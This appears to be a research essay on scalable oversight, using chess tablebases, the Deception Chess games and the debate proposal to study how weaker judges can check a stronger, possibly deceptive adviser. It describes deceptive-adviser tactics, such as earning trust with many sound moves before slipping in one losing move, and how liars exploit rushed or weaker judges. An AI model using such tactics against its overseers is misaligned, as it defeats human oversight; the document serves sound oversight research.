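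The grandmasters never saw the directions themselves. They received puzzles in three phases, with four puzzles in each phase for each of three or four ideas:

1. They chose a move in each position without help.
2. They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred move and part of its analysis.
3. They chose moves in new positions illustrating the same ideas.

The published percentages correspond to these scores:

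| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%). One grandmaster studied an idea that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and found none of AlphaZero's four moves at first and two of four afterwards. In one of the study positions, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained that the pawn move weakens Black's position and gives White a target for an attack.

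The teaching did not convey another idea, playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one example before any teaching, but rejected its move in a later one because Black could try to hold on to the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to general principles about material and king safety. They also point out that AlphaZero's training did not reward it for winning quickly, so it sometimes chooses a slow plan where a person would simplify. Database play is hard to follow for the same reason, since it does not favor the lines that people find easiest.

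The improvement is encouraging, but the study was too small to establish how much the teaching contributed. Grandmaster 4 solved only one more puzzle than before. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The puzzles after the teaching were different from those before it and may have been easier. No comparison group spent the same time on the positions without AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The player who started with no correct answers improved most, as one would expect if that first score was partly bad luck.

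Other features of the design may have hidden some learning. The players had limited time and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, and their answer counted as wrong.

The grandmasters' success is limited evidence of how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn, because the researchers had filtered out ideas that another AI system could not pick up from examples. It also provides no evidence about whether people could learn moves that serve no general idea.

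A more serious problem for oversight is that the study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The positions had too many pieces for any tablebase, so nobody knew whether AlphaZero's move was the only good one, or good at all. A grandmaster who learned to predict AlphaZero perfectly would score 100% but would also approve all its mistakes. Researchers could separate understanding from imitation by repeating the lessons with solved endgames and including positions where the engine's preferred move is wrong. A player who had only learned to imitate the engine would choose the wrong move in those positions.

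## How to score a judge

An experimenter has to score a judge's verdicts on good and bad moves separately, because a judge who merely imitates the engine will do well on the good moves and fail on the bad ones. With solved positions, the test could run as follows:

1. The experimenter draws positions from a tablebase, leaving out lost positions and those in which every legal move keeps the result.
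2. The strong player, without access to the tablebase, chooses a move in each position.
3. The judge sees the position and the move. Some judges see nothing else, while others also see the engine's evaluation, its expected line of play or an explanation in words.
4. The judge accepts or rejects the move and gives a probability that it is sound.
5. The experimenter looks up in the tablebase whether the move was a mistake.

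The experimenter should ask judges whether a move keeps the best available result, because a judge asked whether it is "good" might reject a move that wins slowly. Several moves often keep the result, so the experimenter should also tell judges that a move can be correct even if they would have preferred another.

### Four measures and two baselines

The detection rate D is the share of mistakes that the judge rejects. The false alarm rate F is the share of correct moves that the judge rejects. Neither means much alone, since a judge who rejects everything detects every mistake.

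Precision is the share of rejections that are right. Unlike D and F, it depends on how common mistakes are. If m is the share of moves that are mistakes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{mD}{mD + (1-m)F}$$

A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often moves are actually sound. For example, about 80% of the moves it calls 80% likely to be sound should be sound. A judge that can't tell sound moves from unsound ones can still be well calibrated if it gives every move a probability equal to the overall share of sound moves, so calibration can't replace the other measures.

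The judge also has to beat two simple policies. One is to always play the engine's move, which leaves the engine's error rate unchanged. The other is to always play the judge's own move. Measuring the second requires the judge's own moves in the same positions, preferably from a separate session, because people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. A judge adds something only if playing the engine's move after accepting it, and their own after rejecting it, leads to fewer mistakes than either policy.

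### When mistakes are rare

With a small search, Leela's strong network made 36 mistakes in 2,055,004 queen-against-queen positions. Suppose a judge detects 90% of mistakes and wrongly rejects only 1% of correct moves. The table compares this judge's results on Leela's own moves with its results on a test of 400 moves in which the experimenter has planted 200 mistakes.

| | Leela's own moves | Half planted mistakes |
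|---|---|---|
| Mistakes shown | 36 | 200 |
| Correct moves shown | 2,054,968 | 200 |
| Mistakes rejected | 32 | 180 |
| Correct moves rejected | 20,550 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.16% | 99% |

On Leela's own moves, only about one in 635 of the judge's alarms is right. The judge's verdicts are 99% accurate overall, but accepting every move would be 99.998% accurate.

Acting on the judge's alarms could add far more mistakes than it removes. Suppose the judge plays their own move after each rejection and is wrong 6% of the time, the average for the Lichess players whose endgames Salant and Spenkuch graded. The false alarms alone would then add about 1,233 mistakes, while the correct alarms would remove about 30. The judge's own moves would have to be wrong less than about 0.16% of the time to do better than trusting Leela.

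The same judge could be very useful for deciding which moves to check more thoroughly. It rejects only 1% of moves, but these include 90% of the mistakes, so rechecking them alone would be far more efficient than rechecking every move. This requires a better checker, though. For a superhuman engine, the obvious candidate is a longer search by the same engine, which sometimes repeats the mistake.

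### What planting fixes and what it distorts

No person could judge two million moves to measure a detection rate on the 36 mistakes among them. With 200 planted mistakes, the experimenter can estimate a detection rate of 90% with a standard error of about two percentage points. However, the 99% precision results from planting the mistakes. To estimate precision outside the test, the experimenter has to put the measured D and F into the formula with a realistic m.

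That calculation needs a very accurate estimate of the false alarm rate, F. If a judge accepts all 200 correct moves in a test, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. For half the alarms on Leela's moves to be right, F would have to be about 0.0016%. Showing that F is that low would take roughly 190,000 correct moves without a false alarm.

The calculation also assumes that judges behave the same way when mistakes are rare, and research on visual search suggests they may not. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

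In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated *sensitivity*, a person's ability to tell targets from other items, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but it made people require much more evidence. This shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

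If chess judges react in the same way, a half-planted test will overstate both how many mistakes they catch and how many false alarms they raise. In the standard model, the evidence for a mistake follows one bell curve for correct moves and another of the same width for mistakes, and the judge rejects a move when the evidence passes a threshold. Suppose the judge with D = 90% and F = 1% keeps the same insight into chess but raises the threshold until F falls to 0.1%, which lowers D to about 70%. On Leela's moves, the judge would then catch 25 of the 36 mistakes and raise about 2,055 false alarms.

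The direction of the shift is also uncertain. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification tasks without feedback, people become *more* willing to report a category as it gets rarer. An experimenter could measure the direction in chess by running the test at two rates of planted mistakes, such as 50% and 5%. The judges shouldn't learn during the test which of their verdicts were right, because a supervisor seldom does.

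Planting can also help judges during real work. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea by asking people to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real images contained a T. People found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed 50 extra images with a T into 250 real ones and gave feedback on the extra images.

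In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra images. If this applies to chess, planting obvious blunders will keep a judge alert to obvious blunders but do little to help the judge detect subtle ones.

### Choosing the moves and positions

Random mistakes would make the test too easy, because many give away a piece. A strong engine's mistakes are more plausible. In one position that Haque and colleagues analysed, moving the king to b5 wins and moving it to d6 only draws. Leela's network gives the two moves almost the same policy, 0.0728 and 0.0702, and gives the drawing move a slightly higher value. In another position, only a pawn move to d4 wins, but Leela still picks a drawing king move after 1,600 simulations and switches to the pawn move at about 2,700.

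An experimenter can get more natural mistakes by turning off the engine's search. Without search, Leela makes 3,075 mistakes in queen against queen instead of 36, but a short look ahead would expose most of the extra ones, and a human judge can look ahead too. A detection rate measured on the 3,075 may therefore overstate how well the judge would detect the 36 that Leela makes with search on.

Judges can also guess the answer from the position alone. In queen against rook, the network without search was wrong in 2% of drawn positions and 0.15% of won ones. If the experimenter took mistakes from the engine's errors and correct moves from a random sample, a judge could score well by rejecting moves in positions that look drawn. Blunder potential would provide a similar clue. Showing each position with a correct move to one group of judges and with a mistake to another removes both clues.

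In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had a language model write wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, based on conceptual errors. They told it to remove any stylistic cues that would let a weak judge spot the wrong answer without following the mathematics.

Anyone can look up a seven-piece position online in seconds, so human judges would have to work under supervision. An AI judge would need a fixed amount of computing time and no access to tablebases. Playing the position out is a legitimate way to check a move, and an experimenter could allow some judges to do it to measure how much it helps. Those judges' scores would not apply to an overseer who has to decide before seeing any consequences.

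Judges may also remember the value of a textbook position. The experimenter can make a position without pawns harder to recognise by rotating or reflecting the board, which doesn't change its value. Judges are even less likely to remember random tablebase positions, though these look less like real games. If the judge is a language model, it is difficult to rule out that its training data included the position or its value.

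### Asking which of two engines is better

Another proposal is to have players choose between two advisers. A player would first play games with help from an engine close to their own strength, then from a series of stronger ones, and record a rating with each. The player would then receive advice from two engines at once without knowing which was stronger. In one version, the player would see only the engines' preferred moves and evaluations. In others, the player could also examine the engines' lines of play, or use the engines freely and even have them play each other.

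If the player can tell which engine is better, their rating with both engines should be close to their rating with the better one alone. A player who can't tell will do worse. An experimenter could vary the engines to find out whether players can distinguish an engine rated 1800 from one rated 2100 more easily than one rated 2700 from one rated 3300, and whether they side with the weaker engine because it agrees with them more often.

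A single move may reveal very little about a player's strength. A 300-point Elo lead gives an expected score of about 0.85 per game. If a game were the sum of thirty equally important and independent moves, the lead on any one move would be worth about 300/√30 ≈ 55 points, or an expected score of 0.58. If a few blunders decide the game instead, two strong engines will make equally good moves most of the time and differ only at critical moments. The results from solved endings fit the second description better.

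Solved positions would make this experiment much more efficient. The experimenter could show only positions where one engine's move preserves the result and the other's doesn't, and ask which move is better. Each answer could be marked right or wrong without playing out a game. Guessing would score 50%, and a judge's general reluctance to reject moves would no longer affect the score. But a supervisor with one engine and one recommended move can't make this comparison, so the results would probably overstate the judge's ability.

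### Scoring schemes in oversight research

Judges who trust everything are also a problem in oversight research. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer to their mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would produce accurate verdicts without providing any oversight.

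Their alternative is the *agent score difference*. Let p₊ be the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after a system has argued for it, and p₋ the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after a system has argued for that. The score is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_+ - \log p_-$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because both probabilities are 1.

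In practice the researchers used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(p₊ − p₋), with a maximum of 2. In a small trial with 100 problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the judge scored 1.37 to 1.42 after debates between two systems, 1.24 without hearing any argument, and 1.23 after hearing one side. When it could question a single system arguing for an assigned answer, its score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so the conversation left it much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

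For a judge who only accepts or rejects chess moves, p₊ − p₋ becomes D − F. Accepting every move and rejecting every move both score zero, and the judge with D = 90% and F = 1% scores 0.89 out of a possible 1. The score is a sensible measure of how much a system gains by giving sound answers, which is what the benchmark is for. But it is a poor guide to whether to believe an alarm, because it doesn't depend on how rare mistakes are.

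Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since a powerful system might need only one bad action to get past the judge. With a solved ending, an experimenter could list the mistakes that nearly every judge accepts.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge who rejects a solution has found what is wrong with it. It includes correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. A judge first labels a solution correct or flawed, then has to identify the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but clearly worse at the second. Programming arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason were especially hard. The best model identified the fault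 in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%.

The first task also shows why baselines matter. Recchia and colleagues score it with F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Half the science solutions are correct, so a judge that accepted all of them would score 0.67, which makes the best model's 0.80 less impressive than it looks. Only 62 of the 222 medical solutions are correct, so a judge that accepted all of them would score 0.44. A single clinician scored 0.55 on this set, and the best model scored 0.94.

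Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws on purpose is somewhat artificial, and that deceptive systems may make different kinds of errors. They also relied on a language model to decide whether a judge's description of an error matched the expert's. Chess allows a cleaner check, because a judge who rejects a move could name the reply that refutes it, and the tablebase would show whether the answer is right. This works best when only one reply refutes the move, because otherwise a guess may succeed.

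### The nearest experiments

No one appears to have published the full test, in which people or weaker AI systems accept or reject a superhuman player's moves on tablebase positions. A small trial with a language model as the judge would be easier to miss than one with people. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that questions about confidence and reliance on advice are less developed for artificial players than for human ones. Salant and Spenkuch's trial, in which players classified highlighted moves, had exact answers but no superhuman adviser.

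*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports the closest experiment on advice, which used human advisers. In it, 102 tournament players in Lebanon evaluated 20 positions by choosing one of four answers, then saw an adviser's answers and could revise their own. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, was right 75% of the time. The other, a casual player, was right 15% of the time, less often than chance. An engine supplied the correct answers, so they were estimates rather than exact values.

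| | Before advice | After advice | Trusting all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker players, good adviser | 32.9% | 42.5% | 75% |
| Stronger players, good adviser | 41.2% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Weaker players, poor adviser | 29.4% | 26.1% | 15% |
| Stronger players, poor adviser | 42.4% | 38.4% | 15% |

With the good adviser, both groups did far worse than if they had copied every answer. With the poor adviser, they did slightly worse than if they had ignored the advice, though chance could explain that difference. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players who didn't know which adviser they had could tell good advice from bad. When these players disagreed with the adviser, the weaker ones kept their own answer 64% of the time and the stronger ones 80%. The advisers gave only an evaluation, with no reasons or lines of play, so the players had little to check.

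*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to the test's format. In each of 30 chess puzzles, 100 people chose a move, saw an AI suggestion, made a final choice, learned how good it was, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The suggestions were right 80% of the time in one part of the experiment and 20% in the other. The published data include each suggestion's rank among the best moves, so other researchers could estimate how often people followed good and bad suggestions. Even in the 80% part, the AI was wrong far more often than a superhuman engine would be, and the feedback could have changed how readily people rejected the AI's suggestions.

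Confidence ratings may be more informative for some verdicts than for others. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two faces matched and then received AI advice. They were more confident when they rightly rejected bad advice than when they made an error. But when good advice led them to correct a wrong first answer, they were no more confident than when they made an error. A supervisor who discounted hesitant verdicts would lose many useful corrections.

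Other recent experiments used only good advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes about 300 players, 36 of them with master titles, who played full games with highly accurate AI recommendations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Connect Four and Othello endgames to study what people learn from an AI assistant. The assistant was given the optimal move every time, so participants had no bad recommendations to catch. Participants who reasoned aloud with the assistant tended to do better afterwards without help (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22).

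These correlations don't establish that reasoning aloud caused the improvement. But the researchers could turn the set-up into a test of judges with one small change, which is to give the assistant a losing move to recommend in some of the puzzles.

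## Judging advice from a stronger player who may be lying

An adviser who deliberately recommends a losing move is more dangerous than one who does so by accident, because the liar can pick the mistake that the player is least likely to notice. Miller and colleagues proposed training chess programs to give such deceptive advice, so that people could practise dealing with a powerful AI system whose aims they cannot verify.

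In one proposal, a player faces an opponent of equal strength and gets advice before every move from a program far stronger than either. This adviser was rewarded in training either for the player's wins or for the player's losses. The player knows how likely each type of adviser is, but not which one they have.

The training would involve four programs: the player, the opponent, a helpful adviser and a hostile one. They would learn from millions of games, much as AlphaZero did, and people could later replace the player. An adviser's message could be a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The advisers would have more computing power than the player, which would make them stronger.

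The opponent would train separately, by playing against itself, so that it never learns to exploit the presence of an adviser. Miller and colleagues expect that people will first ask a powerful AI system about the natural world, which does not adapt to their having help. To find out whether the player listens, the experimenters could make it commit to a move before it sees the advice. The player could then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed.

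The main measurement would be the lowest probability of a helpful adviser at which the player stops ignoring all advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because the player would need more initial trust to benefit at all. No one appears to have published results from training such a set of programs.

### When blind trust pays

A low threshold does not always mean that the player is good at judging advice. Suppose there is a prize behind one of N doors, and only the adviser knows which. A player who guesses finds the prize with probability 1/N. A player who follows the advice finds it with probability p, the chance that the adviser is helpful, because a hostile adviser will name an empty door. Following is therefore better whenever

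$$p > \frac{1}{N}$$

With ten doors, a player who cannot evaluate the advice at all still does better by following an adviser that is 85% likely to be hostile than by ignoring it.

In chess, too, if a helpful adviser is always right and a hostile one always wrong, blindly trusting the adviser helps when p, the probability that the adviser is helpful, is greater than the player's own chance of being right. For a whole game between equal players, the threshold is about 50%. A player who benefits from advice when p is 40% or 20% must be telling some of the good advice from the bad.

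For single moves, the threshold depends heavily on the position. The Lichess players whose endgames Salant and Spenkuch graded were right about 94% of the time, so on an average move they should trust an adviser blindly only if it is more than 94% likely to be helpful. In positions with a blunder potential of 0.95, where the simple model of amateur play gives an error rate of 56%, the threshold falls to 44%. An experimenter who used only very hard positions might think players had judged the adviser well when they had followed it only because their own moves were likely to be wrong.

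Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's estimate of its winning chances to identify hopeless positions, where it has nothing to lose by following advice. They also suggest a form of Go in which the player tries to maximise its final score, since bad advice can then almost always lower that score.

### How an honest adviser can earn trust

A helpful adviser cannot prove that it is helpful by saying so, because a hostile one can say the same. The helpful adviser has to do something that a hostile one would not copy. Game theorists call the outcome a *separating equilibrium* if the two types behave differently enough for the player to tell them apart, and a *pooling equilibrium* if they behave alike.

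Miller and colleagues give an example in which a player opens two doors in turn, with advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A helpful adviser names the great prize first. If the player finds it, they can trust the second suggestion too, because a hostile adviser would never gain by giving away the great prize.

This stops working if one door hides a trap that goes off only when the player opens that door second, and the trap does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would then give away the prize to lead the player into the trap. Chess is closer to this version because only the final result counts, so a hostile adviser can recommend thirty good moves to get the player to accept one losing move.

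A lying adviser takes a risk by recommending good moves before a bad one. The good moves may lead to a position that the player can win without help. The opponent may also fail to punish the bad move, giving the player time to notice what was wrong with it.

A helpful adviser's best move may look like sabotage, so it may do better to recommend a move that the player will recognise as sound. In the endings that Salant and Spenkuch graded, 69% of the available moves kept the win, so an adviser would often have a natural-looking move to offer that still wins. In the position where only the king move to e6 wins, the adviser would have to arouse suspicion or give up the win.

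### The two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 a group of people played a version of this game without training any programs. The organiser, who uses the name Zane on the forum LessWrong, reported the opening game in *Deception Chess* (2023). A weak player faced a chess program with help from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make the player lose. They discussed the moves in an online chat. The group held two games, with these approximate ratings:

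| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | Alex, 800–900 on the US scale | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 on the US scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | 1500–1600 on the US scale | 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time used | 2.5 of 3 hours | Just over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

By these estimates, Alex's expected score without help would have been about 0.09, so the advice probably helped overall. But some of the good advice came from the liars, who recommended sound opening moves to gain trust. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, suggested an inferior queen move. Aphyer, one of the liars, said this was probably a plot and argued for a different queen move, which was the best move available.

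Adam, the other liar, proposed White's first serious mistake, a pawn advance at move 17, and drew little objection. Near the end, Zane rightly recommended pushing a pawn to f7 to reach a won ending, but nobody trusted the move because it looked like a sacrifice. Alex won anyway, helped by several mistakes from the program. By then Adam had admitted to lying, which left two candidates for the honest adviser, and Alex gave a 70% probability that it was Aphyer.

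In the second game, Max often misunderstood chess notation and at one point moved the wrong pawn. Max made the decisive mistake at move 22, when Max's knight could capture a rook. Blake, a lying adviser, recommended the capture. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that it was a terrible blunder, but Max was worried about the clock and took the rook at once. White captured Max's queen on the next move. Max could have avoided this by exchanging queens before taking the rook.

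A player could have caught this lie by looking just one move ahead. It worked because Max was a beginner in a hurry with conflicting advice. Oversight could realistically fail this way, but the case isn't evidence that the advice was too deep to check.

In both games, the result poorly reflected how well the player had judged the advisers. Alex won while trusting a liar. Max lost despite being sure that Blake was lying. After the game, Max learned that there had been two liars and correctly named Henri as the other with 90% confidence. Zane had hoped to run longer games with more participants, but the series ended after two games.

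### What the participants disputed

Zane thought confusion over notation had distorted the second game. One reader objected that people who rely on AI systems for help with hard technical problems will also be confused about basic things, and that a good adviser has to prevent such errors. Another replied that a player who kept getting the notation wrong would lose even if every adviser were honest. A comparison game with three honest advisers would have shown how much of the damage came from the lies.

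Zane also worried that the liars seemed to gain an advantage as the skill gap widened. The advisers could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general strategic ideas, and Conor found it harder to justify good moves that way. One reader concluded that a debate cannot help a judge who is too far below the debaters in skill, since both sides can appeal to general rules, and which rule applies depends on the details of the position. With only two games, the difference could also be due to chance or to the notation.

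Several people suggested using single positions instead of whole games. A hostile adviser may need to lie only a few times in a game, so players spend most of their time on moves where every adviser gives sound advice. In a whole game, the player can also work out who is lying from how earlier advice turned out, but a supervisor facing an irreversible decision may not have that chance.

Another suggestion was to let the advisers play test games against each other before every move and have the player copy the winner. Zane ruled this out because nobody can go to a distant galaxy to test a plan for controlling a powerful AI system before using it. But it is hard to forbid test games while allowing discussion. If one adviser points out that a rook move loses a piece, another gives a reply that wins it back, and a third finds an answer to that, they are playing the game out in words. One reader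 proposed limiting each adviser to a recommendation and one answer to a question from the player.

### Debate as a game played in front of the judge

The practice that Zane banned is the basis of a well-known proposal for scalable oversight, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

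Later research calls the alternative *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one expert, who may be dishonest. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the expert's answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The hostile chess adviser is a consultant in this sense.

Irving and colleagues use Go to explain why a second system should help. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can propose a reply, and the two can play on until the game ends, when even the novice can see who has won.

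One of Leela's mistakes shows how this would work in chess. With a pawn one step from promotion, Leela moved its king to c3, which lets Black draw by a stalemate trick if White promotes to a queen. Suppose a dishonest debater claims this king move wins, and an honest one claims it only draws. The honest debater can play out the trick on the board, and a judge who knows only the rules can follow it.

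A clever liar would avoid the stalemate by promoting to a rook. Neither side could then force a win, and the honest debater would have to hold the draw until the fifty-move rule ended the game. The judge would still reach the right verdict, but only after a much longer game. The move that does win, king to d3, would lead to checkmate within about 30 moves if the honest debater played well.

The judge sees only one line out of a huge number, but each debater has chosen its moves to give its side the best chance. If Black had a better defence, a strong debater playing Black would have used it. One game between strong, evenly matched opponents is therefore good evidence about the lines they didn't play.

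Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when those pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. In those debates, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When it could change its claimed digit during the debate, the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4%. In chess, this would be a reason to make each adviser state the result it expects before the advisers play out a line.

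### Where playing it out fails

Many arguments about chess never reach the end of the game. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) wrote both sides of two arguments between imaginary AI systems and asked readers which move they would play. In one position, a player rated 2100 on the US scale chose the weaker of the two moves and dismissed the honest side's argument against it as nonsense. Another reader, rated about 1450 on Chess.com, at first agreed with the honest side but switched because that side's supporting line was too long to verify. The two moves were close in strength, so these errors are not very serious.

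The second position had a much clearer answer. The honest side recommended moving a pawn to h3, which an engine rated about two pawns better for White. The dishonest side recommended moving the same pawn to h4, which left White about two pawns worse. After questioning both sides at length, the 1450-rated reader was 75% confident in the dishonest one and chose its move. Even after following the engine's refutation for six moves, the reader could not see why Black was winning.

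Willis concluded that arguing over tactical lines would not settle such a dispute, because there are too many continuations, and that both sides could appeal to general principles equally well. But the format left out rebuttal, an important part of debate. The two sides answered only the reader's questions, so the honest side never got to point out the refutation. Willis was also much weaker than an engine, which limits what this trial can show about arguments between superhuman players.

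With stronger debaters, the length of the win becomes a problem. The win that starts with the king move to e6 takes 262 moves. A patient judge could watch all 523 single moves in under an hour and a half, at ten seconds each, and would only have to check that the moves were legal and the last one was mate. But the honest debater has to avoid mistakes all the way. If it kept the win with probability 99.9% on each move, and its mistakes were independent, it would get through 262 moves without a mistake

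$$0.999^{262} \approx 77\%$$

of the time. At 98% per move, the chance is about 0.5%. The liar, who claims that the position is a draw, needs only one mistake from the honest side, so in a position like this it may well be easier to lie than to refute the lie.

Irving and colleagues have a partial answer for questions that would take too long to settle. If a debate can last only 100 statements, a debater may claim that the game cannot be settled in that time. The two sides then play, one trying to win quickly and the other to delay. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the judge accepts that the question is too hard. That outcome is better than a wrong verdict, but it doesn't tell a player which move to make.

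Two copies of the same program may also share a blind spot. In the Go problem where only K1 wins, KataGo never chose that move in a search of 200,000 positions. Two copies debating each other would probably never mention K1.

### Catching a program that is sometimes wrong

A weak player can sometimes catch a program's mistakes by making it play against itself. *Playing Chess With the Devil* (Lipton and Regan, 2015) starts with a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and the player doesn't know which one. For simplicity, every game ends in a win or a loss.

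The player tries each legal move and lets the program play both sides to the end. If the program's recommended move leads to a win, the player makes it. If it leads to a loss and another move leads to a win, the player switches to that move. This works because a bad recommendation can look good only if the program makes a second mistake later in the line, and the program is limited to one. With 30 legal moves and 60 further single moves in each line, the player needs about 1,800 moves from the program.

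The cost rises quickly when the program can make more mistakes. In *Games With Oracles That Lie* (2015), Regan describes a way to play perfectly with two programs that together are wrong in at most k positions. If the game can last h more single moves, the time needed grows as

$$h^k$$

For a game of 60 single moves, this is 3,600 when k is 2 and nearly 800 million when k is 5. The number k includes mistakes in every position that could arise, not just those reached in the actual game. With a search of 400 simulations, Leela made 46 mistakes in the queen-against-rook ending alone, so a guarantee of perfect play is far out of reach for real engines. Playing the lines out could still catch many of their errors.

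The method allows for deliberate mistakes, as long as there are few of them. But a hostile adviser that detects it is being tested can lie in every test line, and then k is no longer small.

### Why a won position need not have a short proof

A proof that a position is won has to deal with every defence. If Black has three serious replies at each of 20 moves, the proof may have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines, although some will lead to the same positions. Saavedra's win is easy to prove because Black has so few useful replies. If every won position had a short proof, a single adviser could present it, and the player wouldn't need a debate.

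Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this more precise. Irving and colleagues consider a judge that can do only calculations whose time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, which is called polynomial time. What this judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

| Help for the judge | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|
| None | P, those it can solve alone |
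| One argument from one adviser | NP, those with a short proof that it can check |
| A debate of polynomial length | PSPACE, those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take |

In a debate, the statement under dispute has the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in turn, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that one debater can open with a statement after which, whatever the other replies, it can make another, and so on until it wins. A forced win in chess has the same form, with moves in place of statements. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect debaters will produce the right answer.

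Regan considers chess on boards of any size and limits the length of the game to a fixed power of the board's width. Deciding whether a position is won is then PSPACE-complete, so every other problem in PSPACE can be turned into this one. If every won position had a short proof that was easy to check, the problem would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

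This result concerns boards of growing size, so it does not settle any particular position on the ordinary board. The king move to e6 may have a neat explanation that nobody has found. But we have no general reason to expect one, and an adviser who cannot give a short reason for a move may still be honest.

Debate can also settle some claims about collections too large to inspect. De Man's program counted about 59 billion White wins among 295 billion positions in one ending. If one debater disputed that total, the other could give a total for each half of the positions, and the challenger would say which half was wrong. Repeating this on the disputed half would narrow the disagreement to a single position after at most 39 halvings, and the debaters could then play that position out. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

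They present the complexity results as an analogy. The proofs assume debaters that always find the best statement and a judge that never makes mistakes, and neither assumption holds for engines and people.

### Labelling every piece of advice

The results of the Deception Chess games did not show which advice was bad, so the organiser had to work it out afterwards with a fallible engine.

Solved positions would give every recommendation an exact label. An experimenter could give both the helpful and the hostile adviser access to a tablebase and hide it from the player. The helpful adviser would always recommend a move that keeps the result. The hostile one could recommend either sound moves or mistakes, and any mistake would be deliberate because the adviser could see in the tablebase which moves are sound.

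After each recommendation, the player would say how likely the adviser is to be hostile and, separately, how likely the move is to be sound. These judgments take different skills, as when Alex wrongly trusted Aphyer at move 21 but still played the right move by following the advice. An experimenter could also tell different groups that the adviser has a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of being helpful, and measure the threshold that Miller and colleagues wanted to find.

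Judging positions would be far more efficient than playing full games. A player could judge 100 positions in under three and a half hours at two minutes each, while 100 games at two and a half hours each would take 250 hours. With evenly matched sides and no draws, the share of wins in those 100 games would still have a standard error of five percentage points.

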